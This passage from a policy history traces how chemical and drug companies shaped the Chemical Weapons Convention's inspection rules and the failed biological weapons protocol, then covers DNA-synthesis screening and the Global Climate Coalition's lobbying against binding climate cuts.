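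Governments disagreed about how to set the thresholds for Schedule 2. The United States wanted to base them on the quantity that would matter in a war. It proposed requiring plants to declare production above 1 tonne of an ingredient a year and inspecting those that made more than 10 tonnes. East Germany replied that nobody could agree on how much would matter in a war. It suggested giving each ingredient its own threshold, based on the amount needed to make 1 tonne of a chemical weapon.

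The treaty uses the thresholds that the United States proposed for most Schedule 2 ingredients and for Schedule 3 declarations, which are required above 30 tonnes. Companies worried that low thresholds would bring inspectors into small research laboratories, and the American approach made this less likely. But these were government proposals, and the record does not show how much companies influenced them.

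Industry's influence is clearer in the defeat of a proposed fourth schedule. It would have covered extremely poisonous chemicals that no army had used but that might become weapons later. Plants that made them might have been able to switch quickly to nerve agents. Western companies objected that thousands of compounds could qualify, many of them in secret drug research, and that the inspections would be almost as intrusive as those for Schedule 2. Negotiators dropped the list in 1989 and eventually added only three such poisons to Schedule 2, including the pesticide amiton.

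### One plant under the rules

A hypothetical company that makes 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride a year at a single site must declare its production, because the chemical is on Schedule 3 and the output is above 30 tonnes. Its government has to send the first declaration to the OPCW within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for that country. Each year after that, the company reports how much it made in the past year and how much it expects to make in the next. The plant will not face routine inspections because it makes less than 200 tonnes, but another state could still demand a challenge inspection.

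The company's duties would change if it changed its business:

| What the company does in a year | Must it declare? | Can it receive routine inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 25 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride | No | No |
| Makes 150 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Makes 250 tonnes | Yes | Yes, at most two a year |
| Buys 250 tonnes and uses it, but makes none | No | No |
| Makes 40 tonnes of an unlisted organic phosphorus compound | Yes | No |
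| Makes 12 tonnes of DMMP | Yes | Yes, at most two a year |

Companies that only buy or use Schedule 3 chemicals are exempt, which spares many of the chemical industry's customers. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the talks, acknowledges that several delegations objected to this exemption. They also disliked the inspection threshold, which was close to the highest figure discussed, and a rule that largely confined inspectors to the plant being inspected rather than the whole site.

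Under this threshold, a country with ten such plants on separate sites could make 1,500 tonnes a year without any routine inspections. East Germany had given a similar warning that several small plants could together produce a significant quantity. However, the country's declarations would list all ten plants, so other governments could ask what it was doing with so much of the chemical.

### Industry asks for wider inspections

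In 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts opposed extending the checks on civil industry. In June 1991 they reversed part of that position and asked negotiators to open every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients to random inspection.

The companies had two reasons to support inspections that went beyond the lists of chemicals. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a system based only on the lists would put most of the burden on Western firms, while a broader system would spread it more evenly. A broader system would also discourage governments from making weapons in ordinary plants that the lists did not cover. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their business interests.

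Bernauer had noticed another possible advantage when Western firms supported similar checks in 1989. Inspectors would have limited time, so visiting ordinary plants would probably leave them less time for Schedule 2 plants, whose owners worried most about inspections.

The US government at first favoured the 1991 proposal, but pressed for a narrower definition after realising that routine inspectors might enter secret military sites that made or stored the controlled chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted to protect their young chemical industries. The treaty therefore covers many more plants than earlier drafts did, but fewer than the companies had suggested. It also postponed inspections of the "other organic chemicals" class until the fourth year after the treaty took effect.

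A formula limits how many routine inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites combined:

maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

The cap of 20 greatly affects the chance of an inspection. The last row below uses early US estimates of about 1,000 Schedule 3 plants and at least 10,000 in the other class.

| Declared sites in the country | Maximum inspections a year | Inspections as a share of sites |
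|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 11,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

An American plant of this kind could therefore expect a routine inspection at most about once every 550 years, if inspectors chose among all the declared plants equally. A plant in a country with a small industry might receive one every eight years. In practice, the OPCW weighs other factors, and the smaller country would not necessarily receive all five inspections. Still, the cap gave firms in the largest chemical industries much of the protection they wanted.

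### What inspectors may see in a routine visit

Companies wanted to know in advance where inspectors could go. For Schedule 2 plants, the treaty normally requires a written agreement for each site, which the OPCW and the government negotiate with the owner's close participation. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read, and it can exclude research laboratories, pilot plants and unrelated production lines. Owners of lower-risk plants can usually agree on a simpler plan when the inspectors arrive.

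The agreement can also protect a particular step in a process. A company that uses a secret catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, can give inspectors samples of the raw material and the finished product but withhold the mixture that contains the catalyst. Nuclear firms had won a similar arrangement for their secret processes.

If inspectors become suspicious, they can ask to see more than the agreement allows, and the treaty requires the company to find some way to satisfy them, such as opening more records or covering sensitive equipment and letting them walk through. The Office of Technology Assessment, drawing on the report of the second American trial, suggested that agreements might also allow random samples from undeclared tanks connected to a declared reactor. Otherwise a company could divert chemicals into a tank that inspectors had no right to test.

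Companies also wanted inspectors to interrupt production as little as possible, and the treaty requires this. It also lets a plant refuse an unsafe or unduly disruptive request if the plant can show its compliance in another way.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

The chemical industry preferred routine inspections to challenge inspections, which amount to a public accusation. Firms also expected that governments would rarely request a challenge inspection of a plant that already received routine visits, so accepting routine inspections gave a company some protection.

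Governments argued over how far a state could restrict a challenge inspection. Britain had suggested that the inspected state might offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors watch the site from outside or take samples around it. In later talks, some delegations would allow a state only a few hours to prepare, while others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months.

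Under the final rules, a state gets 12 hours' notice of an inspection and can still negotiate about access after that. At an undeclared site, inspectors may have to wait until five days after the notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Some seats go to countries with large chemical industries, which gives those countries more influence if they think a request is really an attempt at spying.

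Managed access suited companies, but they were not the main reason for it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that US negotiators often spoke of trade secrets, although protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks. Some delegations wanted the right, in exceptional cases, to offer inspectors only a flight over the site. The rules instead require that at least individual inspectors be able to enter certain parts of even a very sensitive site.

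### How the treaty keeps information confidential

Western companies feared that competitors might learn their production plans, process designs or customers' names from the inspectors' files. After firms took up the issue in the late 1980s, France proposed detailed rules that strongly influenced the draft confidentiality annex of 1989.

Negotiators discussed sorting the information into four levels: what the agency could publish, what it could give only to member states, what had to stay within its own staff, and a still more sensitive category. A special unit would decide which documents were confidential, and inspectors would sign secrecy agreements. The 1989 draft also let inspectors leave photographs and plans of a Schedule 2 plant in a sealed container on site, so they could consult them on a later visit without taking them away.

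Some delegations thought firms were exaggerating the danger of leaks. In their view, the simplest protection was to ask only for information inspectors needed. The final annex adopted that principle, though it gave firms no claim against the OPCW if information leaked.

### Why the industry supported the treaty

Chemical companies had good reason to worry about their reputation. During the Vietnam War, the public blamed them for napalm and for Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin. Seven manufacturers of Agent Orange later settled with veterans, and Monsanto's share was about $83 million. In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies no longer wanted the public to associate them with poison gas, and in 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas weapons.

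Reputation explains why companies would not oppose a ban, but it explains less well when they began to work for one. The Chemical Manufacturers Association first supported a ban six years before Bhopal. Bhopal may have strengthened its commitment, but nearly three years passed before the board adopted its 1987 policy.

Companies also had little to lose commercially. By 1978 the American industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it would lose no military orders under a ban. The largest firms already had the staff to comply. American chemical companies spent about $4.9 billion complying with environmental rules in 1992, and at one company with 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time on data for regulators. Carpenter called the cost of the Convention incremental and acceptable.

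Export controls gave firms another reason to want a treaty, and the Canberra statement shows that free trade mattered to them. But the controls of the 1980s came too late to explain the Association's first endorsement. The treaty also offered only limited relief from export controls. Members may not keep trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the treaty's purpose, but they can still control exports for other reasons. American officials did not expect to fully relax their own controls for several years. The treaty even added a restriction, requiring members to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members three years after it takes effect.

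The industry most likely took an active role because companies expected a treaty and wanted to influence it. The Association recognised that if it stayed out of the talks, it might have to live with bad rules written by others. Companies also became much more involved when the Soviet Union began to accept inspections, which fits this explanation. DuPont had also decided to support a limit when it expected stricter rules, but it feared a domestic law, while the rest of the chemical industry faced no comparable threat of domestic weapons inspections.

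These explanations apply mainly to large companies. The Association represented 180 firms with over 90% of American production capacity, but most smaller manufacturers had not followed the talks. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties, but only 110 took part. Many small firms did not yet know that the treaty would affect them. Custom manufacturers, which make small batches to order, would have particular trouble forecasting their production and might have to correct their declarations often.

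### Whether industry weakened the treaty

Companies obtained some rules that make cheating easier. The convention has no fourth schedule, so inspectors have less reason to visit some plants that could make new poisons. Users of Schedule 3 chemicals do not report what they do with them, so inspectors cannot follow a shipment from the factory to its final use. Companies also know beforehand from the site agreements where inspectors are likely to look.

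But tighter thresholds might not have led to many more inspections. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to employ between 250 and 400 inspectors, while more than 25,000 plants worldwide would be open to them. For the first five to ten years, the inspectors would mostly watch countries destroy their weapons and weapons factories. If the treaty had covered thousands more small plants, the OPCW would have received more paperwork but could have visited few of those plants.

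The 1991 proposal also counts in the industry's favour. It would have let inspectors check more kinds of plant than governments were willing to open, and it addressed a weakness in a system based on lists of chemicals. Companies had selfish reasons to suggest it, and it might have drawn inspectors away from the most dangerous plants. The final text avoided most of that risk by keeping stricter inspections for Schedule 2.

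On balance, industry probably made the treaty more workable. The trials showed negotiators which procedures failed in a real plant, and the companies' support removed a likely source of opposition in national parliaments. The exemption for users of Schedule 3 chemicals is harder to defend, because simple reports from large buyers would have shown where the chemicals went without letting anyone into a plant.

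A government that wanted to cheat might avoid declared plants altogether, as Iraq did with much of its nuclear programme. Routine inspections covered declared plants, so they would miss a secret factory whatever the production threshold. Another state would have to demand a challenge inspection, and governments protecting their own military secrets did more than chemical companies to limit what inspectors could see during these inspections.

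## Since 1993: US industry backs chemical inspections and resists biological ones

The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then urged the US Senate to accept them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) also endorsed that treaty, but it opposed routine visits to drug plants under a planned inspection protocol for biological weapons. The United States ratified the chemical treaty in April 1997 and rejected the biological protocol in July 2001.

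### The chemical treaty stalls in the Senate

In 1993 many people in Washington expected the Chemical Weapons Convention to easily win the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which a treaty needs. The armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry all supported it, and Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its chemical weapons. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) blames the long delay on party politics and a slow White House. President Clinton did little to promote the treaty while Democrats controlled the Senate. After the 1994 elections Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He later demanded concessions on unrelated matters, such as reorganising the State Department, before he would release it from committee.

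Industry's endorsement did not win over the treaty's opponents. In July 1996 aides to Helms and to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, called in industry representatives and lectured them for an hour on the harm the treaty would do to their businesses. By late August Republican aides were refusing to meet industry lobbyists. The White House withdrew the treaty in September, when the Senate seemed likely to reject it. The following March a chemical industry executive complained that whenever he lobbies a senator for the treaty, the senator "acts surprised" that the industry supports it (Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

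Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 revived the treaty's prospects in the United States by setting a deadline. Hungary was the 65th country to ratify, so the Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate did not approve it by then, American companies would face the trade restrictions on non-parties that the US government had insisted on including.

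### Who testified on 15 April

Two weeks before the deadline, Helms held a hearing on the treaty's effects on business. He called the treaty "dangerously flawed", and most of the witnesses agreed. The transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Witness | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frederick Webber, Chemical Manufacturers Association | For | The treaty protects trade secrets and its duties are manageable |
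| William Reinsch, Commerce Department | For | Most firms will only fill in a short form |
| Ralph Johnson, Dixie Chemical | Supported the aim but not the inspections | Inspectors would learn how a small firm makes its products |
| Steve Forbes, magazine publisher | Against | The treaty burdens business and cannot be verified |
| Kevin Kearns, US Business and Industrial Council | Against | Mid-sized firms cannot absorb the costs |
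| Wayne Spears, owner of a pipe-fittings company | Against | Foreign inspectors might see his production methods |
| Kathleen Bailey, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Against | Inspections make spying easy and hard to detect |
| Bruce Merrifield, former Commerce Department official | Against | Espionage would erode America's technological lead |

Webber brought a letter signed by about 40 members of his association's board, including executives of DuPont, Dow, Monsanto and Exxon Chemical. The signers wrote that they had tested the record-keeping and inspection rules and found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The White House estimated that about 2,000 American sites would have to report, and that more than 90% of them would only fill in a two- or three-page form. About 140 firms would have heavier duties. Reinsch expected inspectors to visit around 40 commercial sites a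 year.

The manufacturers also warned about exports. According to *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet, their association estimated that restrictions on non-parties threatened $500 million to $600 million in trade a year. This was roughly 1% of the industry's exports of about $60 billion, though the estimate also counted imports. The industry as a whole could have survived the loss, which would have fallen mainly on makers of a few listed chemicals. Still, the estimate gave senators a concrete reason to act before the deadline.

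### What the smaller firms feared

Several opponents argued that the treaty would favour large companies. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a large company, had told the committee a week earlier that big firms' ability to cope with regulation served as "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. This theory, known as raising rivals' costs, fits the case poorly. Most of the about 200 facilities that would have to both report and admit routine inspectors belonged to the association's members. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were mostly small, also supported ratification.

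Some objections came from firms that the rules barely affected. Spears said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain, although the rules exempted plastics makers. An oil company, Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reports for its three refineries. Its letter listed common chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia, but oil refining was exempt. Senator Joseph Biden also pointed out that companies had no duties if they only bought or used the chemicals. The firms were right, however, that a challenge inspection could in principle reach any site.

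Johnson had a better case. Dixie Chemical employed about 200 people in Texas and made none of the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules. But because it made other organic chemicals, it would still have to declare its plant and could then be inspected. He thought a visit might cost $50,000, but he worried more that an inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature and pressure, the catalyst, the ingredients and the reaction time.

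He explained why the large manufacturers might worry less. They made bulk chemicals such as ethylene in plants devoted to a single product, using methods that anyone could license or look up. They competed on scale, location and the price of raw materials. A speciality firm like Dixie made small batches of many products, and its business depended entirely on its private know-how.

Bailey offered some evidence that inspections could expose such know-how. During trial inspections at two chemical plants, government scientists tested samples with an instrument that identifies compounds by separating and weighing their molecules. At one plant, they could still detect a batch three weeks after production ended. At the other, they identified the product and some of the chemicals used to make it from soil and water outside the buildings. Such sensitive tests would also help inspectors detect cheating,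 so limiting them to protect firms would weaken the treaty.

Reinsch replied that inspections of Dixie's class of plants would not start for at least three years and would be rare after that. The Commerce Department would also help the company negotiate which rooms and procedures inspectors could not see. This made a loss of secrets unlikely in any one year, but any loss could still be just as large, and a company with only a few valuable processes could not spread the risk as a large one could.

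Even executives at the same company disagreed. Robert Roten, the president of Sterling Chemicals, wrote to the committee that he could not accept foreign inspectors having almost unlimited access to the firm's data. He estimated that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost at least $200,000. Another Sterling executive, Virgil Waggoner, had just signed the Chemical Manufacturers Association's letter in favour.

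### How much industry's support counted

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. The treaty needed 67 votes, so at least 22 had to come from Republicans.

Industry's support was probably necessary. The treaty would have failed if eight of those 29 Republicans had voted the other way, and one of the opponents' main arguments was the cost to business. Supporters could answer it by naming companies that backed the treaty even though they expected to be inspected. In 1926, the chemical industry had sided with the opponents of the Geneva Protocol.

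The industry had also supported the treaty in 1996, but that was not enough to get it ratified. By April 1997 the deadline was close, Clinton was campaigning in earnest, and prominent Republicans, including former president George Bush and General Colin Powell, had endorsed the treaty. The White House had also accepted 28 conditions on ratification. Krepon and colleagues think that Lott could still have stopped the treaty, and that he used his position to extract concessions.

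### Congress restricts the inspections

One of the 28 conditions bars inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the United States. Inspectors can do some tests on site, but an independent laboratory abroad can settle a disputed result more convincingly than an American one. According to Krepon and colleagues, staff at the White House's National Security Council had offered the ban as a concession before Republican aides insisted on it. Krepon and colleagues considered it unnecessary, because the treaty already let a host country control how inspectors took and analysed samples, and they expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it.

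Another term addressed firms' old complaint that they could not recover losses from the OPCW. The law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro (1997) told its clients that the United States would withhold funds from the OPCW unless the agency waived immunity for staff who misused business secrets.

The law that put the treaty into effect went further by letting the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if the inspection might threaten national security (U.S. Code, *National security exception*, 1998). The Convention gives no state such a right. Amy Smithson, who co-wrote the 1997 study, argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere on US territory. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the treaty's supporters worried that other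 countries would adopt similar provisions.

Industry gained from the ban on exporting samples, but it does not seem to have been mainly responsible for these restrictions. The large manufacturers had already told the Senate that the treaty protected their secrets. The president's right to refuse inspections mattered most for military and intelligence sites, which had also been the hardest problem in the negotiations over managed access.

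The United States was also late in opening its plants to inspectors, and it missed the deadline for its first declarations. Both houses of Congress passed a bill to implement the treaty, but it died because the Senate did not vote on an unrelated measure that the House had attached. A second bill became law in October 1998. In July 1999 the Commerce Department was still proposing its rules (Bureau of Export Administration, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, 1999), and the State Department issued its final rule on samples and inspections that December. Inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000. For about three years, foreign chemical companies had duties that their American competitors did not.

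Industry later wanted to limit what the OPCW did. Cal Dooley, the head of the American Chemistry Council (formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association), addressed the treaty's members in 2016 on behalf of the world's chemical trade associations. His speech, *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, was mostly friendly. He condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria, offered the OPCW technical help and noted that their international association required its members to support the Convention.

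But he objected to the OPCW's growing work on chemical safety and security. He said some of it implied that the industry was fundamentally unsafe and that national regulators were not doing their job. He also argued that the Convention limited the agency's role in helping countries build their own capacities, and that other international bodies already dealt with chemical safety. Companies had accepted weapons inspections but did not want the OPCW to become a general safety regulator.

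### The proposed biological inspections

In September 1996 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* warned that hopes for effective measures against biological weapons would collapse if the United States rejected the chemical treaty. The Senate approved the treaty, but the biological measures still failed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no routine inspections. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a large secret programme after joining the convention, and UN inspectors later uncovered another in Iraq. Members began negotiating an inspection protocol in Geneva in January 1995. The chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages in March 2001.

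Each country would have had to declare its biodefence programmes, its laboratories with the highest level of containment, certain work with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants, including those that made vaccines. A new agency would then have checked the declarations in several ways:

- **Random visits** to declared sites. A team of up to four people would have stayed about two days, after two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much they saw.
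- **Clarification visits**, to resolve questions about a declaration that letters and meetings had not settled.
- **Investigations** of suspected violations, similar to challenge inspections. The agency's council would have had to approve an investigation of a facility before it began.

The random visits would have been shorter and less thorough than the chemical treaty's routine inspections of Schedule 2 plants.

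### Why drug makers objected

PhRMA was willing to accept investigations of specific accusations if the agency first had to show good reason for them, but it opposed random visits. A company might spend more than ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars developing a new drug. A visitor might then learn enough from the production line to help a competitor. If the drug came from a living organism, the organism itself was the secret, and someone who carried off a few cells on a sleeve could grow more.

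The companies also feared for their reputations. A drug plant has fermenters, freeze-dryers and sometimes dangerous microbes, all of which a weapons maker would want. If inspectors left with doubts, the company might be unable to prove its innocence, and patients might hear only that someone had suspected it of making germ weapons.

In 1994 a Russian team visited several American sites, including Pfizer plants, under an agreement through which Russia, Britain and the United States hoped to settle doubts about the Soviet biological weapons programme. One site, in Indiana, was a factory that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons. Pfizer had later used it to make antibiotics. Western participants recalled that the Russians treated the factory as evidence of a continuing American weapons capability.

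PhRMA did not object to international inspections in general. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter in which PhRMA's president urged the government to ratify the chemical treaty and make its implementing law a priority. Few drug plants would have had heavy obligations under that treaty, whereas the biological protocol would have come much closer to the processes that the companies' profits depended on.

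### What the trial visits found

Several governments tested inspections at biological plants. Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant before the negotiations began, and Australia, Brazil and Britain ran further practice visits in the mid-1990s. The organisers generally reported that visitors could check whether a site's work matched its declaration, mainly by touring the buildings, reading records and talking to staff. They also found that managed access could protect commercial secrets.

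These results weaken PhRMA's claim that visits would inevitably expose valuable information, although the visitors had no reason to spy. They do not show how well visits would catch a cheat, because the hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide. The US government did much less testing with its drug industry than with its chemical industry, whose trade association alone had taken part in seven full trial inspections. American negotiators therefore had little evidence of their own to reassure companies or answer their objections.

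Biology also made cheating harder to detect. Material accounting works at chemical and nuclear plants because nobody can make a tonne of nerve agent from a gram of it. But if a strain of bacteria doubles every half hour under ideal conditions, 1 gram becomes about a tonne in ten hours. A real plant would work more slowly and need large tanks and tonnes of nutrients, but a country could still destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it from a hidden vial.

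Imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to culture microbes, can reveal a biological weapons programme. UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more of it than its hospitals could use, which helped force Iraq to admit to its programme in 1995. Two-day visits on the host's terms would have been a poor substitute for those inspectors' access to foreign suppliers' records and their ability to return to sites repeatedly.

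### Who sank the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft and that redrafting could not fix it. He said the draft would do little to expose cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The US government also feared that it would weaken export controls. The talks ended without an agreement, and in December the United States tried to have the negotiating mandate cancelled.

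PhRMA had influenced the American position. For years US negotiators had tried to make visits rarer and less intrusive, and Mahley's point about business information echoed the industry's. The industry's resistance also left the protocol without the kind of supporters who had helped rescue the chemical treaty, and no group of executives was prepared to tell the Senate that the inspections were harmless.

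The US government also had its own reasons for rejecting the draft, and these were probably decisive. European and Japanese drug companies shared many of PhRMA's worries and issued a joint statement with it, yet their governments were ready to accept the draft. Tóth had also met many of the industry's demands, for example by letting the host control access during random visits. If commercial secrecy had been the only obstacle, the United States could have asked for more protection instead of abandoning the text.

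Military secrecy was harder to accommodate. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that US agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials described the work as defensive. Declarations and visits might have exposed such projects or made them look like violations. The new Bush administration was also sceptical of treaties in general and had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

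The protocol might have failed even with American support. China, Iran and several other countries had serious objections to the draft, partly because they wanted fewer export controls on biological technology. PhRMA made it easier for the US government to reject the protocol, but the government would probably have rejected it anyway.

### Why the two industries disagreed

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
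|---|---|---|
| Value of secrets at a site | Often modest for bulk chemicals, high for speciality firms | High for new drugs, and a few stolen cells could be enough |
| How well inspections detect cheating | Fairly well at declared plants, where inspectors can test samples and compare quantities | Poorly, because stocks can be destroyed and regrown |
| Trade penalty for staying out | A ban on trade in some chemicals after three years | No comparable ban in the draft |
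| When firms became involved | From 1978, and closely from 1987 | Mostly after negotiations had begun in 1995 |

The first two differences probably mattered most. A drug company had more to lose from a visit than a maker of bulk chemicals did, and it could argue that the world would gain less. Dixie Chemical's testimony supports this reading. The company belonged to the chemical industry, which supported inspections, but its secrets were more like a drug maker's and it had similar fears.

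The trade penalty explains less of the industry's support. It put only about 1% of American chemical exports at risk, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association endorsed a ban long before anyone drafted the penalty. The penalty mattered mainly because it gave the Senate a deadline.

Early involvement is harder to judge, because it may be a result of support as well as a cause. Chemical firms took part early because they wanted the ban and thought they could tolerate its rules. But their involvement also changed those rules, and the trial inspections gave them reasons for confidence that drug makers never got. More trial inspections at American drug plants in the mid-1990s might have narrowed the disagreement over secrecy, but they could not have solved the problem of regrown stocks.

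### DNA sellers and mandatory screening

Gene-synthesis companies, a newer branch of the biological industry, have been more open to binding rules. They make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. A customer could use this DNA to build a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample of it. Many companies therefore screen orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check that the customer is a legitimate researcher.

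Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2009 several large sellers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common procedure, and in 2010 the US government published nonbinding guidance. This arrangement is weak because a customer whom one company refuses can go to another. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them.

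Screening also raises costs for careful companies. Software flags many harmless orders that a trained biologist has to review, and a competitor that skips this work can deliver sooner and charge less. Several leading sellers have therefore supported mandatory screening, which would remove that advantage. It would also raise their rivals' costs, while companies that already screen would spend little more. Unlike PhRMA's members, these sellers would not have to show foreign inspectors how they make their products. The rule could make the public safer even if it also helped them commercially.

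Their interest in regulation has limits. Short pieces of DNA are harder to match to a single organism, so a rule that covered them would produce more false alarms. Audits, liability for missed orders and requirements to share customer information would add costs even for companies that already screen.

The US government first tried to create a requirement through its research budget. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screened orders. It initially covered pieces of at least 200 DNA letters, and was to cover pieces as short as 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days and to propose ways of covering buyers without federal funding. The deadline passed without a replacement.

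Purchasing conditions bind customers and affect sellers only indirectly, whereas a law could bind every seller. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. The European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. If only one of these laws passed, sellers elsewhere could still undercut the companies it covered, unless it also applied to imports.

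### New talks on biological verification

In December 2022, more than 20 years after Mahley's speech, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider, among other things, how to check compliance. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not reach agreement in time.

The United States has shown new interest in the idea. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not say what data the system would use, or whether drug companies would have to supply any.

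## 1989 to 2026: oil, refrigerant and plastics firms face new limits

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business when it agreed to stop making them, and it expected to sell a replacement. Its record suggests that firms resist a limit most when it restricts their main product and they have no substitute to sell. Three later disputes test this prediction. They concern binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, a phase-down of the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, and a proposed cap on plastic production.

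### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, a US business group, set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the scientist James Hansen warned Congress about global warming. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, testimony and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 members to 79 in two years. It aimed to avoid mandatory cuts like those the Montreal Protocol had just imposed on CFC makers.

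The coalition's membership broadly fits the prediction. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of members on average, and oil and gas organisations about 15%. Coal companies had little else to sell, and power companies could switch fuels only by abandoning plants they had already paid for. But these figures don't show who controlled the coalition, and the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, represented all the major oil companies in it from the start.

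The coalition argued that the science was uncertain and that cuts would damage the economy. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, it also called for developing countries to cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle says it made this demand because developing countries would never agree, which would rule out binding cuts for anyone. Firms can therefore ask for the same limits on everyone to block a treaty, as well as to make one tolerable.

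The coalition urged the Senate to approve the climate convention that governments signed in 1992, which contained no binding cuts. The following year it lobbied successfully for a national climate plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate numerical limits with deadlines, which was a setback for the coalition.

In December 1995 the coalition's own scientific advisers told it that virtually all the arguments of climate sceptics were false, but it kept disputing the science. It joined an attack on Ben Santer, a lead author for the UN's climate science panel, whom critics accused of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Governments endorsed the panel's report the next summer, and one panel official called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective".

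Its economic arguments probably worked better. In 1998 it publicised a study estimating that the Kyoto Protocol would cost a family of four $2,700. An article citing a coalition study put losses at up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists who wrote the coalition's studies, later said they had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act.

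### Who stopped the Kyoto Protocol in the United States

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The coalition had worked with the sponsors, Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, to gather support. It and other trade associations then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

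The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, required industrial countries to cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2012 and set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001. According to talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June, Bush rejected it "in part, based on input from you".

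That remark is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, since officials had reason to flatter their visitors. The unanimous vote suggests that the treaty would have struggled even without a campaign against it. American trade unions also feared that factories would move to countries without limits. After Kyoto the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, but most members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway and saw no need to pay. The coalition probably did more to harden the Senate's position than to create it.

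Saudi Arabia and allied oil exporters opposed binding cuts in the negotiations themselves and asked for compensation for lost oil sales. They also blocked a rule that would have let the climate convention's members decide important questions by vote, so these decisions still require consensus. Some American energy lobbyists advised Gulf delegations, but these governments had their own reasons to resist, since they depended on oil revenue. They could not stop the adoption of the Kyoto Protocol. American companies had more influence in Washington, where foreign governments had no vote on ratification.

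### Why BP, Shell and DuPont left

BP left the coalition in October 1996 and Shell in 1998. Most of the large oil and car companies followed, under pressure from shareholders and environmental campaigners. In March 2000 the coalition restricted membership to trade associations, which let companies support it without being listed as members. It announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

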